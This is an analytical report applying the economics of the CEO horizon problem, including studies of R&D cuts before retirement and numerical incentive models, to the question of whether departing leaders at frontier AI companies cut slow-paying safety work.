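# Do departing leaders at frontier AI companies cut slow-paying safety work?

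## What is the horizon problem, and why ask about it at AI companies?

The horizon problem is the tendency of executives who expect to leave soon to favour results that arrive before they go. Economists disagree about how common it is, and some doubt that it shows up in company spending at all. Kalyta (2006), in *Accounting Discretion, Horizon Problem, and CEO Retirement Benefits*, gives a compact definition: the problem occurs when a manager expects to stay for less time than the firm's best investments take to pay off. A chief executive with two years left, looking at a project that pays in eight, will bear the costs and miss the returns. Those two years are her career horizon, the time she expects to remain in the post. (Many studies cannot observe what executives expect, so they count the years left until normal retirement age.)

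The idea goes back at least to 1982, when the accounting scholars Smith and Watts reasoned that a departing manager would pick a project with higher earnings now over one worth more in total. *Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991) put the term into wide use. *The CEO Horizon Problem and Managerial Slack in China* (Fang, He and Conyon, 2018) traces the incentive to the "no tomorrow" feature of a departing executive's contract, meaning that the executive will be gone when the consequences reach the company.

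Ramanan and Gong, in *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem*, track R&D intensity at the American drug maker Eli Lilly, for example. R&D intensity is research and development spending divided by sales or, in other studies, by total assets. Lilly's fell from 20.75% of sales in 2005 to 18.76% in 2007, about when its chief executive, Sidney Taurel, retired. It immediately rose again under his successor, to 21.13%.

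That looks like the textbook pattern, but research spending can fall as a share of revenue while rising in dollars, if sales grow faster than the research budget. And in Ramanan and Gong's model, shareholders themselves want research trimmed before a chief executive retires, because he gains from publicising good news about drug projects and withholding bad news, and the damage grows with the size of the projects. One company's figures can't show which explanation is right.

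### Why research spending is the usual test

Part of the answer is accounting. KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) explains that American rules, little changed since 1974, require a company to charge research costs against earnings in the year it incurs them. Suppose a firm spends $50 million on an office building with a working life of 25 years. Its accountants spread the cost and charge about $2 million a year. If the firm spends the same amount on laboratory research, they charge all $50 million this year. Cancelling the research would therefore raise this year's pre-tax profit by $50 million, compared with about $2 million for cancelling the building.

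Managers also have more discretion over research than over most costs. A firm has to pay its rent, interest and taxes, but usually nothing obliges it to start next year's research programme. According to a research summary from the Frankfurt School, a German business school, cutting research or capital spending immediately raises earnings and free cash flow, which analysts and investors use to value a firm. The lost benefits are typically years away. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's earnings therefore gains from the cut, while the successor has to explain the lack of new products in development.

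Executives who are staying also cut research to improve quarterly earnings. *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* cites a 2005 survey in which most executives said they would pass up a worthwhile project rather than miss a short-term earnings target. So a small research budget in a chief executive's last year is weak evidence of a horizon problem on its own. The evidence also has to show that she cut more than she would have if she were staying.

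### The argument about AI companies

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Safety work is the research, testing, security and oversight these companies use to try to prevent harm from their models. Some of it brings benefits quickly, such as a test that catches a dangerous fault the week before a release. Slow-paying safety work is work that people expect to bring benefits only years after the company spends money, staff time or computing time on it, such as research into how humans could control AI systems more capable than themselves. A safety lead heads a safety team, with or without control of its resources.

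The worry about departing leaders then runs as follows:

1. Leaders who foresee leaving favour results that arrive before they go.
2. Leaders at frontier AI companies often leave soon.
3. Some safety work pays late, and the company is free to cut it.
4. The leaders who leave control the resources that this work needs.
5. Nothing offsets the incentive.

Conclusion: leaders cut slow-paying safety work before they go.

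Economists dispute whether chief executives cut long-term investment as they near departure. In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* (1992), Gibbons and Murphy gave three reasons to expect investment to drop in a chief executive's last years. Executives' remaining time in office is, on average, short compared with how long many investments take to pay off; bonuses tied to accounting earnings are an important part of their pay; and they respond to those bonuses in predictable ways. But Gibbons and Murphy found that spending on R&D and advertising tended to be largest in those years. A year earlier, Dechow and Sloan had reported that R&D spending was lower in those years. Liu and Liu, in *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee*, call the research since then inconclusive, and Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon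 CEOs*, shows that the answer tends to depend on the study's design.

It is easier to document that leaders often leave AI companies. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 counted at least 11 senior executives and project heads who left OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026 (*OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路*, 2026). In June, two senior Google AI researchers left for OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week (Southern, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, 2026). In February, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team resigned, and two co-founders left xAI within 24 hours (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

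Without knowing how many leaders stayed, or how long people last in similar jobs elsewhere, we can say only that exits are frequent enough to make the question worth asking. Leaders who leave soon also may not have expected to. High turnover might itself create that expectation, since an executive who has watched 11 colleagues leave in a few months may well doubt that she will still be there in three years. But this is a guess about how people think, and counting departures doesn't test it.

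Whether companies are free to cut safety work depends on the work. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations whose staff will assess its models from inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this as something no one was forcing OpenAI to do, although OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies and the US government. A company can later drop work it took on voluntarily, with some damage to its reputation. But the horizon argument applies only to work that is both optional and slow to produce results, and this work produces results fairly quickly. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports.

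The claim that nothing offsets the incentive is the boldest of the five, because several things could. Liu and Liu suggest that the corporate evidence may be mixed because boards see a retirement coming and rewrite the chief executive's pay so that cutting research costs him money. Retained equity, meaning shares or share-like claims that an executive still holds after leaving, could also offset the incentive, since a disaster after the exit would shrink its value. Some leaders will also have a legacy motive, a wish to be remembered for good results or simply to bring them about.

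Subordinates who expect to outlast a chief executive can also put pressure on him, because they can withhold their effort or quit. Economists call this internal governance. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that AI companies are open to such pressure because they fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys and that hiring and keeping talent will become harder.

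The effect of reputation is harder to predict. Kalyta notes that the horizon problem is most pronounced at retirement, because an executive who is moving to another job still has to worry about his reputation with employers. Leaders who leave AI companies often do move to another job in the field. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* describes one who went to work at Anthropic under Jan Leike, himself once head of safety research at OpenAI. Someone hoping for a job like that has good reason not to gut a research programme before leaving. Yet Fang and colleagues describe a labour market in which employers judge executives largely on near-term performance, which would push a job-hunting executive towards quick, visible results. The incentive to protect research probably dominates for a safety researcher, but I would not be surprised if a head of product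 favoured quick results.

### Which departures and which leaders count

A departure can change an executive's spending decisions only if the executive expects it while still making them. A fixed-term contract is a clear example because it puts the end date in writing. In a study reported by strategy+business, chief executives with five-year contracts spent 20% more on capital projects in the first year of the contract than in the last.

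Fidji Simo's departure from OpenAI shows why an executive's exit after cuts to long-range work is not enough to establish a horizon problem. Simo, who ran the company's applications business, went on medical leave in April 2026 and gave up the post in July because of a chronic medical condition, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). She had also played an important part in OpenAI's retreat from exploratory projects such as video generation and hardware, according to 智东西. Her exit cannot explain those cuts unless she already expected to leave when she backed them. A plainer explanation is that OpenAI was concentrating its resources on business customers and revenue.

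Outsiders see only the public announcement of an exit, which does little to show whether the exit was foreseen or sudden. On 9 July 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. Fifteen days is too short to reshape a research budget, but the executive may have decided to leave months before the announcement.

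It also matters whether the departing leader sets budgets or has to ask for them. After a security incident involving an OpenAI model and the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to its president, Greg Brockman, in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Only someone who controls resources can order that. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had taken a back seat to new products, which suggests he had argued for priority and lost. A leader in his position who expects to leave might argue less hard for safety work, but cannot cut a budget that other people control.

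Job titles do not reveal who has authority over safety work. Johannes Heidecke was OpenAI's head of safety systems until he resigned in July 2026, but Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to a new vice president of research and safety. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists a different man as leader of the Safety Systems team from 2024 on.

The order of events can rule some cases out. Leike had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had been central to it. OpenAI dissolved the team after both men had left, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, so neither of them made that decision.

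## How does a coming exit change what an executive will fund?

Take an executive who can approve or refuse a research project. Her bonus is a fixed share of each year's earnings, and she owns some of the company's shares, which she will sell when she leaves. Her personal gain from funding the project is roughly:

**gain = −bC + b × (returns received before exit) + s × θ × N**

C is the project's cost and b is the share of earnings she receives as a bonus, so bC is the bonus she gives up when the cost lowers this year's earnings. The middle term is her bonus on what the project earns while she is still in the post. N is the project's net value to the firm, which is its total returns minus its cost. s is the fraction of the firm she owns, and θ (theta) is the part of N that investors have built into the share price by the time she sells. The formula leaves out tax, interest and, for now, any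 motive other than money.

Suppose the project costs $10 million today and returns $4 million a year in years 3 to 7. The returns total $20 million, so N is $10 million and the firm should fund it. The executive expects to leave after year 2, owns no shares, and gets a bonus of 1% of earnings. Funding the project costs her $100,000, and she gets none of it back because the returns start after she has gone. If she stayed through year 7, she would also collect 1% of the $20 million, for a net gain of $100,000. She would lose $20,000 if she left after year 4 and gain $20,000 if she left after year 5.

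Her decision here depends only on when she expects to leave. If she thinks she is equally likely to leave after year 2 or stay through year 7, her expected gain is zero. If she thinks the early exit is more likely, she leans towards refusing, even if she ends up staying for a decade.

Spending the same $10 million on a building, with the cost spread over 25 years, would reduce her bonus by only $8,000 over two years.

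Owning shares can change the executive's decision. If she owns 1% of the firm and investors fully understand the project (θ = 1), her stake rises by $100,000, which offsets her lost $100,000 bonus. With 2%, she comes out $100,000 ahead. But if investors have priced in only a quarter of the project's value by the time she sells (θ = 0.25), the 2% stake gains only $50,000, leaving her $50,000 worse off. With that stake, she will fund the project only if the share price reflects more than half of the project's value when she sells.

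Discounted at 10% a year, the same project is worth about $2.5 million to the firm today. It is still worth funding, but she would need a stake of about 4%, rather than 1%, to break even.

### How much of a project reaches the share price

θ should be close to 1 when investors expect a project to pay off, because they will bid up the shares long before it does, but it can be lower when they can't judge the spending. Froot, Perold and Stein illustrate this in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* with two imaginary companies that each add $100 million to their research budgets and will eventually earn $300 million from it. Company A's shareholders understand the research as well as its managers do, and the company's market value rises by $200 million at once. Company B's shareholders see only that earnings have dropped by $100 million. They can't tell whether the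 company has made a good investment or its existing business is failing, so they may reasonably mark the shares down.

So θ can be negative for Company B. If investors treated the $10 million project above as a plain loss, the firm's value would fall by $10 million, and the executive with a 2% stake would lose $100,000 in bonus and $200,000 on her shares by funding it, or $300,000 in total. A bigger stake would make her more reluctant. According to Froot and colleagues, this kind of underinvestment requires managers who care about today's share price, shareholders who cannot tell good spending from bad, and a share price that responds to current profits.

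Managers can have reason to cut slow-paying investments even when investors are not naive. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models managers who sell part of their shares at the current price and can raise this year's earnings by giving up investments that outsiders cannot see. Suppose a manager sells a tenth of her shares each year, the discount rate is 10%, and every extra dollar of earnings leads investors to expect 20 cents more in each later year, which adds $2 to the share value. The extra dollar is then worth $1.20 to her today: the dollar itself plus a tenth of the $2. She bears only nine-tenths of the later cost because she has sold the other tenth of her shares. She will therefore turn down any hidden investment that returns less than about 47%, although shareholders would accept any return above 10%.

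Investors in Stein's model know that managers pad their earnings, so they discount the earnings managers report. An honest manager would suffer the same discount, so she pads her earnings too. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

How far this applies to research is less clear. Companies report R&D as a separate item, so investors can see the amount even if they cannot judge the quality. Stein's examples of hidden investment include better service to clients and low prices meant to win market share. He also expected young companies to feel less of this pressure, because investors can learn little from the current earnings of a firm whose main product does not exist yet. The same may well be true of a company whose value rests on AI models it has yet to build.

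Slow projects are especially exposed, because investors know less about the distant future. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023), in *The Horizon of Investors’ Information and Corporate Investment*, tested whether this affects what companies spend. They searched regulatory filings for phrases such as "5-year strategic plan", found planning horizons for 3,925 firms, and averaged them by industry. The overall average was 4.45 years. They gauged how much investors knew by how well stock analysts' forecasts predicted actual earnings.

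When forecasts beyond two years improved, firms in industries with long projects raised investment more than firms in industries with short ones. When short-term forecasts improved, the pattern reversed. Both effects were stronger where managers had more reason to care about the current share price, for instance because their pay depended on it. Dessaint and colleagues did not study departures, and they had to assume that analysts know about as much as investors do. Still, their results are good evidence that managers invest less in projects whose payoffs investors can't forecast, as one would expect if θ is low.

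### Horizon problems and externalities

In another case, the project still costs $10 million and produces $4 million a year in years 3 to 7, but the firm receives only $1 million a year and the public receives the rest. The firm gets back $5 million of the $10 million it spent, so N is −$5 million. Society as a whole is still $10 million better off.

The table gives the gain or loss from funding each version for an executive who owns no shares.

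| | Firm receives $4m a year | Firm receives $1m a year |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves after year 2 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| She stays through year 7 | +$100,000 | −$50,000 |

The executive who is about to leave would lose the same amount on either project, so she refuses both, and we can't tell why from her refusal alone. The executive who stays funds the project that pays the firm (left-hand column) and refuses the one that mostly benefits the public (right-hand column). The coming exit therefore changes the decision only on the first project, which is a horizon problem. A profit-seeking executive would refuse the second however long she stayed, because most of the gains go to people outside the firm that pays for it. Economists call this an externality.

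Much AI safety work could belong in the right-hand column. A company that spends money to prevent an accident may never recover the cost if the accident would mostly hurt other people and the company would not have to compensate them. Keeping the same leader for 20 years would not change that. To show that a leader's short horizon caused a cut, one would need evidence that a leader with the same authority and the same view of the company's interests would have kept the work if she had expected to stay.

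Shares also affect the executive's incentives differently in the two columns. If she holds a 2% stake when she leaves and θ is 1, her $100,000 loss on the project that pays the firm becomes a $100,000 gain. On the project that mostly pays the public, her loss doubles to $200,000, because her shares fall by 2% of $5 million. Retained equity can therefore ease a horizon problem while making an externality worse. The exception is harm that leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers for the company. Those costs belong in N, and a leader who holds shares has reason to avoid them.

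A legacy motive adds a term m × V, where V is the net good the executive wants to bring about and m is how much of her own money she would give up for each dollar of it. The exit date does not appear in this term. V can also include benefits to the public, which N leaves out.

Both versions of the project have a total net benefit of $10 million. A departing executive with no shares would fund either one if she valued each dollar of that total at more than one cent. With a 2% stake and θ = 1, she would have to value each dollar at more than two cents to fund the version that mostly helps the public.

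One or two cents per dollar is a small amount, and directors and investors surveyed by Edmans, Gosling and Jenter for *CEO Compensation* rated intrinsic motivation and reputation above incentive pay as motivators of chief executives. But m may differ a lot between projects. A leader who wants credit rather than the result will prefer work that people will later associate with her name. The personal loss also grows with the budget. At one cent per dollar, a $500 million programme puts $5 million of her bonus at stake.

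Pressure from colleagues who are staying would make it harder for a departing leader to refuse to fund slow-paying safety work. *Subordinate Executives Horizon and Firm Policies* cites studies in which subordinates steer firms towards long-term value.

### Why a board might leave the problem in place

The obvious remedy is to make the executive keep her shares until the project has produced its returns. By then the share price reflects the project's value, so θ is 1 for the shares she still holds. Ramanan and Gong agree that, in principle, a retiring chief executive who owned the whole firm and could not sell until her research had succeeded or failed would invest like one who was staying. They doubt that firms can go that far, because executives value delayed money less and want some money to live on in the meantime. They cite figures from 2006 to 2008 showing that deferred pay for chief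 executives of large American companies averaged $2.2 million, while their total pay averaged $5.66 million a year.

Deferring only some of an executive's share sales reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The executive with a 2% stake and θ = 0.25 at exit loses $50,000 by funding the original project. If she sells three-quarters of her shares when she leaves and keeps the rest until year 7, she loses only $12,500. If she keeps a third, she breaks even. But she would still refuse a project costing $10 million with a net value of $6 million, which the firm should want.

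An executive's stake also depends on the terms of her shares and options, which usually vest, or become fully hers, only after some years. Laux (2011), in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, shows in theory that long vesting periods can encourage short-termism when the board might replace a chief executive before her options vest. If she would lose unvested options on dismissal, she has a strong reason to produce good results before the board decides whether to keep her.

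Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied companies that let options vest early and found that chief executives with more short-term incentives spent less on long-term investment. Over the next year, these executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received. More of them also left voluntarily. The change in pay seems to have led to both the cuts and the exits, which makes it harder to attribute the cuts to a coming exit.

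Marinovic and Varas (2019) argue in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* that even the best available pay contract can create a horizon problem. In their model, a chief executive can improve this year's measured performance by working harder or through manipulation that damages the firm later.

Suppose an executive will serve for five years. Pay that depends on year 5 results motivates her to work that year. It also discourages her from manipulating results in years 1 to 4, since the damage would show up in year 5, but it tempts her to manipulate results in year 5 itself. A board that worries about manipulation will therefore keep short-term rewards low at the start and defer much of her pay. As her tenure runs out, the deferred pay comes due faster and depends heavily on short-term performance, while fewer years remain in which bad consequences could reduce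 it. As a result, manipulation rises in her final years, even though the board designed the contract to limit it.

The board could counter this by tying her wealth to the firm's results after she retires, and the best contract in the model does some of that. But she dislikes risk, so the firm would have to pay her extra for bearing the risk of its share price. Since her effort no longer affects the firm after she retires, the firm's only benefit would be deterring manipulation. Marinovic and Varas conclude that firms gain more by deferring pay within an executive's tenure than beyond it, and that some manipulation is worth tolerating.

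In the running example, suppose the executive's bonus share rises from 1% to 3% in her last two years, while she still has a 2% stake that investors price correctly. She would then lose $100,000 by funding the project instead of gaining $100,000.

Marinovic and Varas use "externality" for costs that fall on a chief executive's own company after she leaves. In this report's terms, that is still a horizon problem, because the costs stay within the company.

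In *CEO Incentives and the Structure of Managerial Contracts*, Giannetti reaches a similar conclusion about chief executives who leave for other firms. When they can change jobs easily and their current firm has weak growth prospects, the best contract pays a bonus that leads them to choose an inefficient short-term strategy. This result may not apply to AI companies, since they hardly have weak growth prospects.

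None of these models measures how often boards face such trade-offs. Research on actual pay does not settle the question either. *Understanding CEO-Employee compensation dynamics* (2026) describes the evidence on tying pay to long-term performance as mixed. But the models do suggest that a competent board might see a retirement coming and still decide that full protection against the horizon problem costs too much. This weakens the common objection that boards can anticipate a retirement and will adjust the executive's pay.

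### Could cutting research protect shareholders?

Ramanan and Gong argue that shareholders gain from research cuts before a retirement. Their argument starts from the fact that companies publish their R&D spending, so a board can monitor it and write a contract that rewards it. They cite a 2004 study by Cheng, who found that pay committees do this as chief executives near retirement. If boards can prevent self-serving cuts, research must fall for another reason.

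The paper's explanation is that a retiring executive knows things investors do not. Suppose a drug project could be worth anything from nothing to $100 million, with every value equally likely, and investors think there is an even chance that the chief executive has privately learned its value. In the model, she can stay silent but cannot lie. If she says nothing, investors will value the project at about $41 million. That is less than the $50 million average because silence is a mild sign of bad news, but well above zero because she may not know the value. She will therefore announce any value above $41 million and keep quiet about anything lower. If she learns that the drug is worth only $10 million, staying silent leads investors to value the firm about $31 million higher than if she disclosed it, just as she is about to sell her shares.

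A chief executive who is staying would gain little from hiding bad news about a drug, since the truth would come out while she was still there. When she is leaving, shareholders cannot use her future pay to punish her for misleading them. Her successor, who doesn't know what she knew, keeps putting effort into a drug that the firm should abandon. According to Ramanan and Gong, letting the departing executive make the decision instead would not help, because she would keep funding the drug to avoid revealing the bad news.

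A smaller research programme gives her less reason to hide bad news, so the firm makes better decisions about what to continue. If the project were half the size, hiding the same news would add about $16 million rather than $31 million. In the formula, N depends on who is in charge, and a project worth $10 million under a leader who is staying may be worth much less under one who is leaving. The firm loses some good research by making the cut but, if Ramanan and Gong are right, saves more than it loses.

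They show that research would return to its normal level if the law forced executives to reveal everything they knew, or banned them from revealing anything. In either case, an executive would have no choice about what to disclose, and cutting research would not change her behaviour.

Xu and Yan (2011) found that other inventors cite patents from a chief executive's last year less often than patents from her earlier years. Ramanan and Gong point to this finding, which fits their prediction that retiring executives keep weak projects alive. The finding would also fit if the company's research had got worse, or if the executive had rushed out patents to look productive.

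A fall in research spending before a retirement is therefore compatible with both theories, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart. If Ramanan and Gong are right, the cuts should coincide with unusually good news about research, and giving the chief executive more shares should not prevent them. In their model, she cuts research even if she owns the entire firm, as long as she can sell it when she leaves. Under the simpler theory, owning shares should discourage her from cutting research whenever investors understand its value. Dechow and Sloan found smaller cuts among chief executives who owned more shares, which favours the simpler theory.

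## Do executives cut research spending before they leave?

Researchers have not shown that executives generally cut research spending before they leave. Most of the evidence for cuts comes from comparing different chief executives, and Cazier found that the cuts disappear when one follows the same executives over time. The best evidence of cuts comes from less common cases in which illness or bereavement shortens the time a chief executive expects to stay.

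### Why the first studies disagreed

Dechow and Sloan found that R&D grew more slowly in chief executives' final years, while Gibbons and Murphy found, in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, that it tended to be largest then. Both findings can be true. Suppose a company's research budget has been growing by 8% a year and stands at $100 million when the chief executive enters her last year. If she raises it to $103 million, it will be the largest budget of her tenure, but $5 million below the trend. Whether she has cut research depends on what she would have spent if she were staying, which nobody can observe. Most later studies are attempts to estimate it.

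According to Liu and Liu, Butler and Newman (1989) compared firms whose chief executives were in their final year with a matched sample of other firms, and found no sign that the first group had reduced R&D. Matching is useful because a recession should affect both groups. But looking only at the final year may miss cuts that began earlier. An executive who avoids projects that pay off after she has gone will start turning down eight-year projects eight years before she leaves, so her last budget may be no lower than the one before it. By the final year, the board may also have picked a successor, who will want a say in what the company funds.

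Poor performance can look like a horizon problem. Suppose a company's sales fall by 20%. It cuts research to save money, and a year later the board fires the chief executive. Research spending fell just before she left, but she may have expected to stay for another decade when the cut was made. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover*, concluded that poor performance, rather than a short horizon, explained the falls in R&D before chief executives left.

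This explanation works better for dismissals than for planned retirements, since a board doesn't usually choose a retirement date because sales have fallen. Poor performance can also lead a chief executive to expect to lose her job, and she may then cut research because she doesn't expect to be there when it produces results. A study that controls for poor performance would remove the effect of that cut too. Murphy and Zimmerman's result is therefore a good reason to distrust a simple before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't show that struggling executives ignore their own prospects.

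Boards can also hide a departing executive's incentive to cut research by counteracting it. Cheng (2004), as summarised by Liu and Liu, studied the stock options that companies grant their chief executives each year. When a chief executive was close to retirement, the value of new options tended to rise and fall with R&D spending. Cheng found no significant link where there was no particular reason to fear short-term behaviour. This suggests that the directors who set executives' pay reward retiring chief executives for keeping research going.

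Cheng's result is a correlation, and better growth prospects, for example, might lead a company to do more research and its committee to grant more options. But that makes it harder to explain why the pattern would appear mainly near retirement. Liu and Liu's own study of 13,606 company-years between 1998 and 2011 found that retiring chief executives were more likely to cut R&D when they had more power, which also suggests that boards restrain them.

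An executive can also raise reported earnings without cutting research, by adjusting accruals, which are revenues and costs recorded before any cash changes hands. Managers have to estimate many of these, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Liu and Liu cite a 2009 study in which Kalyta found that accruals raised earnings before retirement when the chief executive's pension depended on the company's performance. But a study of Australian companies found no such pattern before chief executives left, and Murphy and Zimmerman found that accruals tended to be lower around a change of chief executive. Adjusting accruals costs the company less than abandoning a good research programme, so some executives with a short horizon may not need to cut R&D.

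### Comparing executives and following them

Cazier's 2011 paper is the most important challenge to the claim that retiring chief executives cut research. He reviewed the earlier studies and found that most of the evidence for cuts was that, at any given time, firms with older or longer-serving chief executives spent less on R&D than other firms. *CEO Characteristics and Firm R&D Spending*, for example, reports higher R&D at firms with younger chief executives.

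But companies don't pick their chief executives at random. The same study found higher R&D spending at firms whose chief executives had advanced science degrees or had worked in engineering or research. A biotechnology company probably hires a scientist because it does a lot of research, and it may hire a younger person for similar reasons.

Cazier studied chief executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American firms, and identified two factors that can produce a misleading correlation between a chief executive's age and research spending. Lammertink's master's thesis, *The CEO career horizon problem* (2022), describes these factors as survivorship bias and the way research-heavy firms select their chief executives.

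The selection problem is that research-heavy firms tend to hire chief executives with longer careers ahead of them. The table shows how this can mislead, using two invented companies that each keep one chief executive for five years.

| | Start | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Drug maker | Chief executive aged 50, R&D at 12% of assets | Aged 55, R&D at 13% |
| Food maker | Chief executive aged 60, R&D at 1% of assets | Aged 65, R&D at 2% |

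Both executives raised research spending by one percentage point of assets as they got older. The younger one spends an average of 12.5% of assets on research and the older one 1.5%, but this 11-point gap exists because the younger one's company makes drugs and the older one's makes food. Comparing the two without accounting for industry would wrongly suggest that executives cut research as they approach retirement.

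Survivorship bias can arise even when all companies hire chief executives of the same age. Suppose ten drug makers each spend 12% of assets on research, ten food makers each spend 1%, and all twenty appoint chief executives aged 50. Together they spend an average of 6.5%. If drug makers replace their leaders more often, perhaps only two of their chief executives will remain at age 63, compared with eight at the food makers. Those ten companies spend an average of 3.2%. Research spending appears to halve as executives age, although no company has changed its budget.

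Controlling for industry removes some of this, but companies within an industry also differ. Cazier instead tracked R&D under the same chief executives over time. Researchers usually do this by measuring each year's spending against the executive's own average. In the table, both executives start half a point below their averages and finish half a point above, so the difference between drugs and food doesn't affect the comparison. Cazier found no evidence that executives cut R&D as they approached retirement.

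In his thesis, Lammertink got different results from the same data depending on what he compared. He studied 290 companies that were in the S&P 500 between 2010 and 2020. When he compared companies with one another, controlling for industry, he found support for the conventional idea that a chief executive's shares and options change how the time left in her career affects R&D. He found no such support when he compared each company only with itself over time. When he followed each chief executive within each company, R&D rose as the end of her career approached.

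A master's thesis deserves less weight than a published paper, and the rise may have little to do with how soon executives expected to leave. If research spending was growing at large companies over that decade, it would also have grown during most chief executives' tenures. But the result supports Cazier's main point, because different comparisons of the same companies over the same years gave different answers.

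Following the same executive over time also has a weakness. Each year brings her closer to leaving and adds a year to her time in the job, so the two effects are hard to separate. Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019), in *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, cite research by Pan, Wang and Weisbach which found that chief executives invest more, and shed fewer investments, the longer they serve. If an executive's growing power adds 5% to her research budget while her approaching retirement takes off 5%, a researcher who follows her will see no change. Cazier's result could therefore hide a modest horizon effect, and Lammertink notes that Cazier did not claim to have ruled one out.

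Fixed-term contracts partly get around this problem, because they can end at very different points in an executive's career. The contract study that strategy+business reported found that investment declined over the course of the contract, after controlling for factors including the executive's age, the company's size and its investment opportunities. This is some evidence of a horizon effect among executives who knew their end dates. However, the 20% gap between first and last years concerns capital projects rather than research. New chief executives may also arrive with plans they want to fund at once, which would make first-year investment unusually high even if they didn't cut spending near the end of their contracts.

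### When illness or bereavement shortens a career

An ideal experiment would tell randomly chosen chief executives that they will be leaving sooner than they thought, then compare their research spending with that of other chief executives. Aktas and colleagues looked for the closest natural equivalent by searching news reports for chief executives of American companies who fell seriously ill, or whose close relative fell seriously ill or died, between 1992 and 2015.

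The search produced 82 cases. To compare the same person before and after the event, Aktas and colleagues dropped 6 chief executives who had only just taken office and 16 who were gone within a year. That left 60 cases: 29 of the executive's own illness, 29 of a relative's death and 2 of a relative's illness. They matched each company with another of similar size, profitability and book-to-market ratio (the accounting value of equity divided by its market value), and compared how the two changed over the three years before and after the event.

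These events shortened careers, making an affected chief executive about 30% more likely to leave in any given year than an unaffected one. Company finances barely predicted who would be affected, as we would expect if the events were effectively random.

The affected companies then spent less on research, buildings and equipment, and paid out more cash to shareholders. The table gives the 2019 draft's main results. Its third column shows the change at affected companies minus the change at the matched ones.

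| | Average at affected companies | Change relative to matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| R&D, share of assets | 3.10% | −0.75 points |
| Capital spending, share of assets | 6.52% | −1.84 points |
| Dividends and share repurchases, share of assets | 4.39% | +2.45 points |
| Return on assets | 6.58% | +1.05 points |
| One-year share return | −2.75% | +10 points |

The fall in R&D is large, at about a quarter of the average. (The draft's introduction gives average R&D intensity as 6.52%, which would make the fall look half as big, but in the draft's own statistics that is the figure for capital spending.) The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 60 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 0.25 to 1.25 percentage points.

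Part of the 0.75-point gap comes from a rise at the matched companies. After allowing for general trends over the years, their R&D intensity rose by about 0.3 points, while that of the affected companies fell by a little under 0.5. When Aktas and colleagues used three matched companies for each affected one, or did the matching a year earlier, the gap shrank to between 0.54 and 0.61 points. The fall at the affected companies is between 0.4 and 0.5 points in all three versions, so it is probably the better number to remember.

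At least half of the affected companies reported no R&D, so the result depends on at most 30 companies. The average cut at those companies must have been at least twice the average across all affected companies.

This study is useful partly because boards often didn't know that their chief executive was ill. American law does not require chief executives to disclose an illness as long as they can still do their jobs. Sergio Marchionne, who ran Fiat Chrysler, had been in treatment for cancer for more than a year when he died in July 2018, and the company learned the details only afterwards. A board that expects a chief executive to retire at 65 can adjust their pay, as Cheng's study suggests many do, but it can't adjust pay in response to an illness it doesn't know about. This could explain why Aktas and colleagues found cuts and Cazier did not.

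However, the affected companies may not be comparable to the ones they were matched with. Aktas and colleagues did not match companies within industries, because competitors react to one another's decisions, so a chip maker could be paired with an insurer. The affected companies spent 3.10% of their assets on research, compared with 1.69% for the matched companies, and held about twice as much cash. Companies that invest heavily often cut back as they mature, and some of the affected ones might have done so even if their chief executives had stayed healthy.

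The sample of 82 chief executives may also be unrepresentative, because it includes only cases that reached the press. The data cover more than 36,000 company-years, and far more than 82 chief executives must have fallen ill or lost a parent, sibling, spouse or child in that time.

It's also uncertain whether a shorter horizon caused the cuts. A chief executive who has cancer, or whose child has died, may have less energy to champion difficult projects or may care less about the company. On average, these shocks reduced a chief executive's remaining time in office by only about five months, counting at most five years ahead. That is a small change compared with the large fall in research, although she may have feared having to leave much sooner than she did.

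Aktas and colleagues split the sample in half by how long each chief executive could have expected, before the shock, to stay. R&D intensity fell by 0.73 points in the half with longer expected careers and 0.74 points in the other half. If horizons were the whole explanation, the first half should have cut more, because those executives had more years to lose. The groups are small, so the comparison cannot settle much, but it gives the horizon explanation no extra support.

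### Whether the cuts did any harm

The companies' profitability and share returns both rose, which one might not expect if the executives were sacrificing the future for quick results. Aktas and colleagues conclude that the cuts made the companies more efficient. They draw on Jenter and Lewellen's suggestion that leaders near the end of their careers find it easier to do things that are good for shareholders but unpleasant for themselves, such as closing pet projects, since they won't have to work with disappointed colleagues for long.

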